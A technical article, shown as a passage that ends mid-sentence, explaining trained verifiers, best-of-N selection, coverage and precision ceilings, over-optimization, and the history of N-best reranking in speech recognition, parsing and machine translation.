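# Trained verifiers and best-of-N reranking as a source of test-time compute scaling

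## What a verifier is and how best-of-N works

Best-of-N improves a language model's answers by using more computation when the model is run. The model writes N answers to the same question, a verifier scores each one, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The verifier is itself a model, trained to estimate how likely an answer is to be correct. In an early application to language models, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) used the method on school arithmetic in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on each query, now often use related techniques, according to Lambert (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

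The main practical question is how much selection by a verifier improves accuracy, and at what point it stops helping. A historical question is how much research on human oversight of AI systems shaped the method's rise. Researchers in that field want reliable judgments of answers that people cannot easily check, and a verifier seems able to provide them.

### Sampling an answer

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it (strictly, the next token, which is a word or piece of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" might put a probability of 44% on "all", 33% on "the", 15% on "your" and 8% on "that". The system writes text by sampling, which means drawing one word at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the word to the end and computes new probabilities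 for the next one. Because the draw is random, the same question can produce a different answer each time, and best-of-N depends on this variation.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. In the formula from the University of Washington's *Large Language Models*, a course lecture, the probability of a word w at temperature T is

P(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T),

where s(w) is the model's raw score for the word and the sum runs over all candidate words. Take the four words above. If their probabilities are 44, 33, 15 and 8 at a temperature of 1, then at 0.5 they become about 58, 33, 7 and 2: the favourite gains and the long shots fade. Near zero, the system picks the favourite every time. Cobbe and colleagues used a temperature of 0 when they wanted a single best guess and 0.7 when they wanted many guesses, since a hundred copies of one answer would give a verifier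 nothing to choose between.

Models do better on multi-step problems when they write out their working, called a chain of thought, before the answer. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a small model to give only final answers, its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. Leading models now score far higher, but they still write out their working, at much greater length.

### One problem, four answers

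In best-of-N, a generator writes the candidate answers and a reward model scores them. "Reward model" is a broad term for any model trained to score answers, often on records of which of two answers people preferred. A verifier is a reward model trained to judge whether an answer is correct. To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues had the generator write 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled each solution by whether it reached the known final answer, and trained a separate model on those labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. Some labels are wrong, because a solution can reach the right number by bad reasoning.

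Here is a problem from GSM8K, the collection of grade-school maths problems that came out with the paper. A kennel keeps three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs. A German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and a Bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The dogs eat 3 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 21 kilograms a day, so the answer is 147. Suppose the generator writes these four solutions:

| Sample | Working | Final answer | Verifier's score |
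|---|---|---|---|
| A | German Shepherd 5 × 7 = 35; Bulldog 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 | 56 | 0.22 |
| B | 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 21 a day; 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.88 |
| C | Bulldog 3 × 7 = 21; German Shepherd 5 × 7 = 35; 21 + 35 | 56 | 0.31 |
| D | German Shepherds 5 × 7 = 35; Bulldogs 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 | 49 | 0.08 |

The scores are made up, but models in the 2021 experiments did give both wrong answers, 56 (from leaving out the number of dogs) and 49. Best-of-N with N = 4 returns sample B, so the user sees 147.

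Majority voting, also called self-consistency, uses no verifier. It samples many answers and returns the most common final answer, which here is 56. Voting works only when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong answer. A verifier can pick a correct answer that is in the minority, but it can also reject a correct majority answer if it gives a wrong solution a higher score. Cobbe and colleagues also tried combining the two methods, so that only the highest-scoring solutions vote. With 100 samples, letting the top three to five vote worked best.

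Neither method can return an answer that the generator never produced. Coverage, the probability that at least one of the N samples is correct, is therefore the highest accuracy any selector can reach.

Best-of-N uses more test-time compute (also called inference compute), which is the computation a model uses to answer rather than to train. Generating four samples takes about four times as much compute as generating one, and the verifier also has to process all four. The term covers other methods too, such as having a single model write a longer chain of thought.

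### When checking is easier than solving

Best-of-N makes sense only if judging an answer is in some way easier than producing one. Cobbe and colleagues assumed this, calling verification "a simpler task than generation in general". OpenAI's announcement of the work more accurately used "often" instead of "in general".

Sudoku is the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easier to check than to find. There are 9^81 ways to fill the grid if the rules and clues are ignored (*When Natural Variables Are Not Enough*, 2026). Solving the puzzle means finding one that satisfies every rule and matches the clues. Checking a finished grid means confirming that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains the digits 1 to 9, and that the grid matches the clues. Completing a generalised Sudoku, on a grid that can grow without limit, is NP-complete. Roughly, this means that anyone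 can check a solution quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. This result does not apply to the ordinary nine-by-nine puzzle, because its size is fixed.

Some factual questions are as hard to verify as they are to answer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, gave the capital of Bhutan as an example in a 2024 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. A person who does not know the capital will not get any closer by thinking for two years, and will not recognise the right name in a list either. Brown used the term "generator verifier gap" for the difference between such questions and problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find, and he placed all problems on a spectrum between the two.

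Verifying an answer can be as hard as producing it, or harder. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them, and that checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives another case. When a question has many right answers, a generator needs only one and can pick an easy one, whereas a verifier has to judge whatever answer it receives, including borderline cases.

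A task can also become easier to verify. Wei notes that an answer key makes any competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a good set of tests does nearly the same for code. Web access makes some facts easier to check. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), the model GLM-4.5 made about 75 tool calls (searches and similar actions) to find a candidate answer to an obscure question, but only 18 to check one. A verifier has little to check when a model recalls a fact from memory instead of looking it up.

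Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks, with each model acting as both solver and verifier. These were general-purpose models prompted to judge answers "correct" or "incorrect", so the study bears only indirectly on trained verifiers. The researchers measured verifier gain, which is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the solver's accuracy. Suppose a solver is right 40% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 36 right ones and 12 wrong ones, for a precision of 75% and a gain of 35 points. If the system resamples until the verifier accepts an answer, accuracy approaches 75% but cannot exceed it, however much compute is added.

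Gains were larger on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions that depend on world knowledge or specialist facts, as Brown's spectrum predicts. But models in the same study gained little from checking their own work, and the newer reasoning models gained least. Lu and colleagues suspect that these models already check their work while solving, because phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family and 73% of answers from the DeepSeek family. Checking by a model from a different family helped more.

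*Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more hopeful result on much harder mathematics. Three leading models each wrote solutions and then graded their own steps. The share of steps they graded in agreement with human experts was consistently higher than the share they had got right. A grader that approved every step would agree with the experts on exactly the steps that were right, so the result shows that the models graded better than blanket approval, which is a fairly low bar.

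### Three uses of a score

Once a verifier exists, its score can do three jobs, and arguments about whether "verifiers" matter often slide from one job to another.

The simplest way to use a verifier is best-of-N, in which the verifier evaluates several complete solutions and the system keeps one. The generator does not change.

A verifier's scores can also guide a search before an answer is complete. Rush and Ritter's *Speculations on Test-Time Scaling* describes a version called beam search, in which the generator proposes several possible next steps, the verifier scores each partial solution, and the system keeps the best few and repeats. In the kennel problem, a good verifier would mark down "German Shepherds 5 × 7 = 35" as soon as it appeared, so the system could drop that solution without finishing it. The verifier therefore has to judge unfinished solutions sensibly. A process-supervised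 reward model (PRM) is a more natural guide for this search than an outcome-supervised reward model (ORM), because it is trained on whether each step was correct rather than only on whether the final answer was.

Finally, the score can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. For reasoning problems, Lambert describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the model towards the correct ones, and repeating the process on the same questions. The reward can also come from ordinary code instead of a trained verifier. A few lines can compare the model's answer to a maths problem with the known answer, and tests can check a program. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a slightly confusing name because most such set-ups contain no trained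 verifier.

Using the verifier's score as a training reward moves the verifier's computation from test time to training time. The trained model then produces a single answer without a verifier. Yet models trained this way tend to write much longer chains of thought, which raises their test-time compute. A system can therefore improve by "thinking longer" without running a verifier when it answers, whether or not one was used in its training.

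Many writers use "best-of-N" and "rejection sampling" interchangeably. Lambert uses "best-of-N" when the system only returns the highest-scoring answer, and reserves "rejection sampling" for when developers train the generator on the highest-scoring answers. Lu and colleagues use "rejection sampling" for resampling until a checker accepts an answer.

### Where the idea came from, and how to tell

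One explanation for the rise of verifiers is oversight, since people will need reliable judgments of answers they cannot easily check themselves. *Prover-verifier games improve legibility* (2024), an OpenAI paper with this motive, describes training a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker verifier could check, and testing whether the solutions also became easier for people to follow. According to OpenAI's summary, the strong model had roughly a thousand times as much pretraining compute as the verifier. A rival explanation starts from games, where programs such as the Go player AlphaGo had already shown how much a machine gains from searching before it moves. Another treats selection as ordinary engineering, since builders of speech and translation systems already knew the simple technique of generating several outputs and keeping the best-scoring one.

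There are four kinds of evidence. Theory can show what follows if a verifier has certain properties, such as the ceiling that precision puts on resampling, but only measurement can show whether a real verifier has them. Controlled experiments keep the generator fixed and add or remove the verifier, so they can isolate its effect, but only for the models and tasks tested, and many of those models are now several generations old. Companies' disclosures about released systems come closest to current practice, but companies choose what to disclose, so the lack of any mention of a verifier is little evidence of whether one was used. Papers, citations, dates and interviews can establish who knew of whose work and what reasons they gave in public. They are much weaker evidence of whether the method would have spread as fast if nobody had been thinking about oversight.

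## What theory says about picking one answer from N

Best-of-N returns a correct answer only if the generator produces at least one and the verifier selects a correct one. Increasing N affects these two events very differently.

### Coverage

Suppose the generator answers a particular problem correctly with probability p each time it tries. One try fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

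coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p = 0.2, coverage is 20% for one sample, 89% for ten and 99% for twenty. Each new sample cuts the remaining chance of failure by a fifth. Coverage approaches 100% for any p above zero, but slowly when p is small. A generator that succeeds once in a thousand tries needs about 2,200 samples to reach 89%.

### The precision ceiling

The simplest kind of verifier accepts or rejects each answer. It is described by its true-positive rate, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts. Analyses such as *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) build on these two rates.

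Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and the system returns one of the accepted answers at random. If each sample has a p = 0.2 chance of being correct, then 100 samples contain on average 20 correct answers, of which the verifier accepts 18, and 80 wrong answers, of which it accepts 8. The verifier's precision, and so the chance that the returned answer is correct, is about 18/26, or 69%.

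As with resampling until a verifier accepts an answer, that precision is the ceiling: 31% of accepted answers are wrong at any N. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Let a be the chance that a sample is both correct and accepted (here 0.18) and s the chance that it is accepted at all (0.26). If the system counts as failing when the verifier accepts nothing, then

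accuracy = (a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)^N].

The bracket is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one sample, and a/s is the precision. The formula holds because picking at random from the accepted answers is equivalent to shuffling the N samples and taking the first accepted one, which is correct with probability a/s whatever its position. At N = 10 the bracket is 0.95, so accuracy is 66%.

| N | Coverage | Accuracy with this verifier |
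|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 18% |
| 2 | 36% | 31% |
| 5 | 67% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 66% |
| 20 | 99% | 69% |
| 100 | 100% | 69% |

With a single sample, the verifier lowers the success rate because it rejects a tenth of the correct answers and there is no other sample to choose. Iyengar found the same effect in data from an AI agent that fixes bugs in real software projects. With one attempt per bug, discarding every fix that scored below 0.5 cut the share of bugs fixed from 32.5% to 25.1%.

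The ceiling is easier to work out using odds. The generator's odds of being right are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The verifier multiplies them by the ratio of its two rates, 0.9/0.1 = 9, which gives 9 to 4, or 69%. Wrongly accepting answers therefore lowers the ceiling much more than wrongly rejecting them. Cutting the false-positive rate from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling to 96%, while accepting every correct answer raises it only to 71%. The ceiling also depends on the problem. With the same two rates, it is 90% when p is 0.5 and 16% when p is 0.02, so the verifier is least reliable on hard problems, where it is most needed.

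A proof checker, which in principle never accepts a wrong proof, has a ceiling of 100%, and its false rejections only cost extra samples. For imperfect verifiers, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, drew a blunt conclusion. If a strong model's accuracy on one try exceeds the precision of a weak model's accepted answers, the weak model cannot catch up by resampling, whatever the budget. (Their "false positive rate" is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, which is 31% in the example above, not 10%.)

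A verifier that gives scores can be made stricter by raising the score an answer needs. Suppose a stricter setting accepts only 50% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. The ceiling rises from 69% to 93%, but accuracy at N = 10 is 63%, a little worse than before, because the verifier often rejects all ten answers. A stricter setting helps only when there are enough samples that the verifier is likely to accept at least one. On the bug-fixing data, Iyengar's planning method used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

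### The distribution that best-of-N produces

Standard best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, without using a threshold. In the kennel problem, where the right answer is 147, suppose the generator answers 49 with probability 20%, 56 with probability 50% and 147 with probability 30%, and the verifier scores 49 lowest and 147 highest. Best-of-4 returns 49 only if all four samples are 49, which has probability 0.2^4, or about 0.2%. It returns 49 or 56 if no sample is 147, which has probability 0.7^4, or about 24%. It returns 147 the other 76% of the time.

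Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, state the general rule. Let F(y) be the chance that one sample scores no higher than answer y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. If no two answers share a score, best-of-N returns y with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

Best-of-N therefore acts like a new generator that moves probability towards high-scoring answers. The usual measure of how far it has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become, and average this over the answers the new generator gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The standard formula for best-of-N is

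KL = log N − (N − 1)/N,

which is about 3.2 nats at N = 64.

OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains the formula by comparing best-of-N to keeping only the top 1/N of the generator's answers. If a system kept only the top 1/64, each surviving answer would become 64 times as likely, and the KL would be log 64, or 4.2 nats. Best-of-64 is a bit less selective, because about 37% of the time none of the 64 samples falls in the top 1/64 and the system returns a lower-ranked answer. This reduces the KL by nearly one nat. The exact figure comes from replacing each score with its percentile u, which is uniform between 0 and 1 for a single sample. The percentile of the best of N samples has density N·u^(N−1), so the KL is the average of log N + (N − 1) log u. For the best of N, log u averages −1/N, so the KL is log N − (N − 1)/N.

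Because the logarithm grows slowly, best-of-N is a gentle way to optimise. OpenAI reported that in its summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-N would need an N of around 60,000 to reach 10 nats.

Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which several papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In the kennel example with N = 4, it gives 0.64 nats, while the true figure is 0.52. The gap widens with N because the formula grows without limit, while the true KL cannot exceed log(1/0.3), or 1.2 nats, the value it would have if the system returned 147 every time. In their own example, a coin flip where heads scores higher, the KL never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula is accurate when the N samples are unlikely to contain the same answer twice, which is a fair assumption for long worked solutions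 but a poor one for a question like "What is the capital of France?".

They also bounded how often best-of-N beats a single ordinary sample, counting ties as half. If N + 1 samples are drawn and N of them go to best-of-N, the top-scoring one is among those N with probability N/(N + 1), so the win rate is at most 80% for N = 4. A win here means a higher verifier score, which doesn't show that the answer is correct. Sampling until a score clears a threshold wins more often for the same average computation. With a threshold that one answer in four passes, it uses four samples on average and wins 87.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the original generator is also larger, at log 4, or 1.4 nats, against at most 0.64 for best-of-4.

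### Measuring every N from one set of samples

To plot accuracy against N, the obvious method is to run best-of-1 many times, then best-of-2, and so on, which wastes a great many samples. OpenAI's post describes a better estimator that reuses one set. Draw N samples, label each as right or wrong, and rank them by verifier score from 1 (lowest) to N (highest). For any n up to N, consider every possible subset of n samples. The sample ranked i wins a subset when the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 samples below it. So the estimate is

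accuracy at n = Σ V(i) × C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed over i from n to N,

where V(i) is 1 if sample i is correct and 0 if not, and C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things from N. The same formula works when V is any other measure of quality. It gives the exact average over all subsets, so it is unbiased, though near n = N there are few subsets to average over and the estimate for a single problem is noisy.

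If one of four samples is correct and the verifier ranks it second, just below a wrong answer that it scores very highly, the estimated accuracy for n = 1 is 25%. For n = 2 the estimate rises to 33%, because the correct sample ranks highest in two of the six possible pairs. For n = 3 it falls back to 25%, because the correct sample ranks highest in one of the four triples. For n = 4 it is 0%, because the higher-scoring wrong answer is always included.

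### Why accuracy can peak and then fall

That rise and fall is not limited to small examples. Researchers call it over-optimization when selection raises a score while true quality falls. Cobbe and colleagues measured a peak at 400 samples, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) charted the decline for reward models that stand in for human preferences in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

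Under the accept-or-reject formula, accuracy only rises toward its ceiling as the system draws more samples, so it never peaks and then falls. When the system picks the highest-scoring answer instead, accuracy can fall, because a single wrong answer with an extremely high score beats every correct answer in the batch, and larger batches are more likely to contain one.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat selection as a contest between two maxima: the highest score among the correct answers and the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped score distributions. The highest of m draws from a bell curve sits at roughly

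mean + (standard deviation) × √(2 log m).

For small N the means decide the contest. As N grows, the standard deviation counts for more and more, and the group with the wider spread ends up on top. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the N at which the wrong answers catch up:

n* = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

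If correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1 against 1.4 for wrong answers, the turning point n* is about 23. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.25, n* is about 3,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore move the turning point by a factor of more than a hundred, which makes it hard to predict. The formula also only roughly locates the peak, because it ignores how many of the answers are correct.

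The starting direction and the final outcome depend on different things, which gives four patterns:

| | Correct answers win the extreme tail | Wrong answers win the extreme tail |
|---|---|---|
| A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy rises, then falls |
| A wrong answer usually outscores a correct one | Accuracy falls, then rises | Accuracy keeps falling |

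Even when correct answers dominate the highest scores, the failure rate falls more slowly than the coverage formula suggests. With bell-shaped scores it falls only as a power of N, rather than exponentially in N as it would with a perfect selector.

Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 problem-generator pairs, with 10,000 answers each, scored by six reward models. Correct answers had higher mean scores, and wrong answers often had larger variance, the combination that produces a peak in accuracy. They also tried an early-stopping rule that fits two bell curves to the scores so far, treats the higher-scoring one as the correct answers, and stops once the number of samples passes the estimated n*. On problems where accuracy eventually falls, the rule beat ordinary best-of-N with fewer samples. On problems where accuracy keeps rising, it did not help. The rule needs no answer key,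 but it depends on correct answers being the higher-scoring group.

Iyengar's result for highest-score selection holds for any distribution of scores. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of correct answers among those at the very top of the score range. A larger N raises the winning score on a given problem, so accuracy can peak and then fall only if, somewhere on the scale, higher-scoring answers are less likely to be correct. Otherwise, accuracy can level off but will not fall.

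Whether the highest-scoring answer is more likely to be correct than the average accepted answer depends on the verifier and the task. Iyengar compared choosing the highest-scoring answer with accept-or-reject judgments by language models, using answers from Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024. The scores came from Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers. On 500 competition mathematics problems, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave 86 to 93% accuracy, against about 81% for accept-or-reject judgments. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it gave about 43%, worse than the 46 to 49% from a single call to one judge. Leading models have since moved well past these accuracies, but the reversal suggests that a verifier that selects answers well on one task may not do so on another.

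### When only parts of an answer can be checked

All of this assumes that the verifier can judge a whole answer, which it sometimes can't. For example, a description of a medical scan may name the right organ but the wrong disease, and the verifier may be able to check only one claim at a time. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) study selection in this setting in *Best-of-Evidence*. Their method breaks the candidates into claims and records which candidates assert each claim and which deny it, so one check can count for some candidates and against others. It then uses a limited budget on the checks most likely to change which candidate wins. With no budget for checks, the method reduces to ordinary best-of-N.

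In an idealised case, checking individual claims takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates cover every combination of six yes-or-no claims. Checking the six claims identifies the right candidate, whereas checking whole candidates one at a time takes 60 checks to exceed 95% success. For K such candidates, the two methods take log₂ K and roughly K checks. Real candidates rarely cover every combination, and a claim on which all the leading candidates agree is useless for choosing between them, however easy it is to check.

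Zhang and colleagues also proved that the expected improvement cannot exceed a limit set by how much the checks reveal about the candidates' correctness beyond what the selector already knew. If the checks mostly repeat what the initial scores implied, no ordering of them will help much.

The tests used four sets of medical image questions, with 16 candidates per question from one model and checks by a larger one. The method correctly answered some questions that ordinary selection got wrong, but it did not help everywhere, partly because the checks were unreliable and partly because the right answer was often missing. At least one candidate was right for 82% of the questions on one set, but for only 61% to 65% on the other three, so more than a third of the questions on those three had no right answer to select.

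### What the formulas assume

The coverage formula applies to one problem with one value of p. Using a generator's average accuracy for p can greatly overestimate coverage across a set of problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small 2024 model, averaged 27% accuracy on 128 competition problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would cover 96% of them. Iyengar's figure from the measured success rates is 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

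*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) shows that although failure shrinks exponentially with N on each problem, the average over problems often shrinks only as a power of N, because the hardest problems come to dominate it. Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across problems. The average failure rate after N tries is then exactly 1/(N + 1), or 9% at N = 10. If every problem had p = 0.5, it would be 0.1%. The paper proves that the power law appears when, and essentially only when, the number of problems with p near zero itself follows a power law. An estimate of the problems' difficulty from relatively few samples can therefore predict how much additional samples will reduce failures. On simulated data, this method needed roughly 100 to 10,000 times less computation than fitting the curve directly.

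Mixed difficulty also gives a reason to stop sampling that doesn't depend on extreme scores. Stroebl and colleagues give a correct answer 1 point, a wrong one a penalty and no answer zero. If every problem had the same p, each accepted answer would have the same expected value, so it would be best either to sample without limit or not to sample at all. Now suppose half the problems have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.02, with the 90%/10% verifier from before and a penalty of 1. The average score is 0.16 with one sample, peaks at 0.24 with three, falls back to 0.16 with ten and approaches 0.06 as sampling continues. The verifier accepts an answer to most easy problems within a few tries, so later samples mainly add wrong answers to hard ones. With a penalty of 4, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested on short programming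 problems.

The verifier's two rates can also change with the difficulty of the problem, and a forecast that ignores this can be far off. On GPQA, Iyengar predicted the gain at N = 64 from taking a majority vote of nine judge calls per answer instead of a single call. The forecast was 10 points with one pair of rates for all questions and 4.6 with separate rates for each question. The actual gain was 4.8.

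The rates also vary with the generator. On one set of programming problems, the share of wrong programs that passed the basic tests ranged from 1.5% for the weak model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, probably because a strong model's mistakes are subtler. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models have more false positives, but they measured wrong programs as a share of all programs that passed. That share can be higher for a weak model because it writes so many more wrong programs.

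Repeated checks are also not independent. Of 11,015 wrong answers to the 500 competition problems, a third got past at least six of eight language-model judges, so a majority vote removes fewer errors than it would if each judge erred at random. Going from one call to nine raised acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%. The proportional rise was larger for the wrong answers, and whenever that happens on a problem, voting lowers the ceiling on accuracy. In practice, the extra calls changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

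Samples drawn separately from one model are independent once the problem is fixed, even when many of them are identical. Candidates become dependent when they share text, as in beam search, where all the surviving solutions may descend from the same early step and a mistake in that step spoils them all. Iyengar's formula does not account for this dependence.

Using several generators helps less than it would if their failures were independent, because models tend to fail on the same problems. An even mix of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B gained 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected from independent failures.

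## Reranking experiments in speech recognition and machine translation

Engineers were generating lists of candidates and rescoring them more than thirty years before the GSM8K verifier. The practice began in speech recognition as a way to save computation, then spread to parsing and translation. The systems below are all obsolete, so the useful numbers are how much selection improved their results and how much a perfect selector would have improved them.

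### The N-best list in speech recognition

A speech recogniser has to weigh the sound, which words tend to follow which, the grammar and the meaning. Chow and Schwartz (1989), in *The N-Best Algorithm*, point out that a single search using all of this evidence would be huge. Grammar links words that are far apart, so the search would have to keep many partial sentences before it could rule them out. They instead apply the sources of evidence in order, starting with those that narrow the field most for the least computation. The recogniser uses these first sources to produce a short list of whole sentences, then uses the sources that need more computation to judge only that list.

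An ordinary recogniser of the time moved through the recording in tiny steps and kept only the best route to each state of its model (roughly, each position inside each possible word). The N-best algorithm keeps up to N different word sequences per state. When two routes give the same words, it adds their probabilities, and it drops any sequence whose probability falls too far below the best one at that state. The sequences left at the end form the N-best list, ordered by probability. Schwartz and Chow (1990), in *The N-best algorithms*, reported that computation grows more slowly than N.

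In one example, the speaker said "Set chart switch resolution to high". The recogniser ranked "Set charts which resolution to five" first and the correct sentence fifth. "Chart switch" and "charts which" sound almost the same but are easy to distinguish with a grammar.

Reranking works only if the correct sentence is on the list, which is the coverage condition. Chow and Schwartz measured how often this held on 215 sentences. With a weak statistical grammar in the first pass, the correct sentence had an average rank of 1.8 and was in the top 24 for 99% of the sentences. With no grammar, it was missing from the list about 20% of the time.

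A list of candidate sentences is also easy to pass to a different system for rescoring. In *Integration of Diverse Recognition Methodologies Through Reevaluation of N-Best Sentence Hypotheses*, Ostendorf, Kannan and colleagues (1991) used a model from Boston University to rescore the top 20 sentences from a recogniser built at the company BBN. The Boston model scored each speech sound as a whole instead of in short slices, which made it too slow to use for the search itself. A weighted sum of the two systems' scores, plus counts of words and sounds, determined the new ranking.

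On the first test set, BBN's recogniser ranked the correct sentence first 71.3% of the time. Rescoring the list with the same recogniser and better weights raised this to 75.7%, and adding the Boston model's score raised it to 79.3%. The Boston model reached only 68.0% by itself, so it presumably helped because it made different mistakes. On a second test set, with a simpler version of the Boston model and no grammar scores, the combination reached 73.0%, the same as BBN's recogniser with tuned weights. The first set also served as development data, which may have inflated the gain there.

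### Training a model to rerank

In speech recognition, the second pass had only a few weights to tune. In 2000, Michael Collins introduced a larger reranker for parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure as a tree. An existing parser produced about 27 candidate trees per sentence, and a second model chose among them using the parser's own probability and some 500,000 features of the trees. Collins and Koo (2005) give the full account in *Discriminative Reranking for Natural Language Parsing*.

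The second model is there to use features that are hard to fit into the first. A parser that builds a tree step by step can use only information that fits into its sequence of steps. Almost every sentence contains a verb, for instance, but that fact is awkward to build into a step-by-step model. A reranker scores the finished tree, so it can check whether the tree contains a verb.

Training adjusted the weights so that the best candidate for each sentence outscored the others, and it penalized mistakes more heavily when the wrong tree was much worse. To generate the training candidates, Collins and Koo split 36,000 sentences into blocks of 2,000 and parsed each block with a parser trained on the other 34,000. A parser does unrealistically well on sentences it has already seen, so without this split the reranker would have learned from unusually good lists. Training a verifier on a generator's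 answers to questions the generator was trained on creates the same problem.

Reranking raised the F-measure, which combines the share of the parser's phrases that were right with the share of the right phrases it found, from 88.2% to 89.75%, cutting the error by 13%. Charniak and Johnson (2005), in *Coarse-to-fine n-best parsing and MaxEnt discriminative reranking*, produced much better lists of 50 trees for a reranker to choose from.

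Translation is harder to rerank because a sentence has many good translations. The usual score, BLEU, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations, with a penalty for being too short. Och, Gildea and colleagues (2004), in *A Smorgasbord of Features for Statistical Machine Translation*, generated 16,384 English translations of each Chinese sentence and reranked the top 1,000. They also asked how well a perfect selector would do with lists of different lengths. The answer depends heavily on whether the selector can see the references that will be used for scoring:

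| List size | BLEU if the selector sees the scoring references | BLEU if it sees a different reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.3 | 28.3 |
| 4 | 30.8 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 33.2 | 29.9 |
| 64 | 35.6 | 30.6 |
| 256 | 37.8 | 31.3 |
| 1,024 | 40.0 | 31.7 |
| 4,096 | 41.8 | 32.0 |

Human translators scored 35.8 on the same measure. The first selector scores higher with 256 or more candidates because it picks ones that happen to share the references' wording. Its translations are very unlikely to be better than the human ones. The second column is more believable, and there each fourfold increase in the list adds less than a point.

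Against that background, the real reranker's improvement from 31.6 to 32.9 BLEU (scored with all four references) is respectable. Most of the gain came from one simple feature, a word-by-word translation model that caught missing words and raised the score to 32.5 on its own. None of the features based on grammar gave a statistically significant gain. One of them took ten processors about five days to score less than 30% of the sentences, and added 0.1 points.

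Using a standard parser's probability in reranking made the results worse. The parser gave higher probabilities to the machine's ungrammatical output than to the human translations, partly because the machine used more common words. A model of grammatical English was unreliable for scoring ungrammatical text, which is a reason to train a scorer on the kind of candidates it will score.

Shen, Sarkar and Och (2004), in *Discriminative Reranking for Machine Translation*, reranked translations with two training methods designed for long lists with no single right answer. One separated the top group of translations from the bottom group and ignored the middle. The other was trained to order two translations only if their ranks were far apart, since the difference between the 100th and the 101st is not useful. On the same data, the two methods' best scores were 32.8 and 32.9, against 32.9 for Och's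 older way of tuning the weights, and the differences were not significant. Neither method trained well with 50 features, most of them individually weak.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding and majority voting

A system can also choose from a list without a second model, by picking the candidate that agrees best with the rest. Stolcke, Konig and Weintraub (1997) tried this for speech in *Explicit Word Error Minimization in N-best List Rescoring* because recognisers chose the sentence most likely to be entirely right, while researchers graded them on the number of wrong words. The two goals can favour different sentences.

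Kumar and Byrne (2004), in *Minimum Bayes-Risk Decoding for Statistical Machine Translation*, applied the idea to translation. The system first generates a list and rescales the model's probabilities so that they sum to 1 over the list. It then needs a loss L(y, y′), a number for how bad it would be to return y if y′ were the right translation. The risk of a candidate is its average loss against the whole list, weighted by probability:

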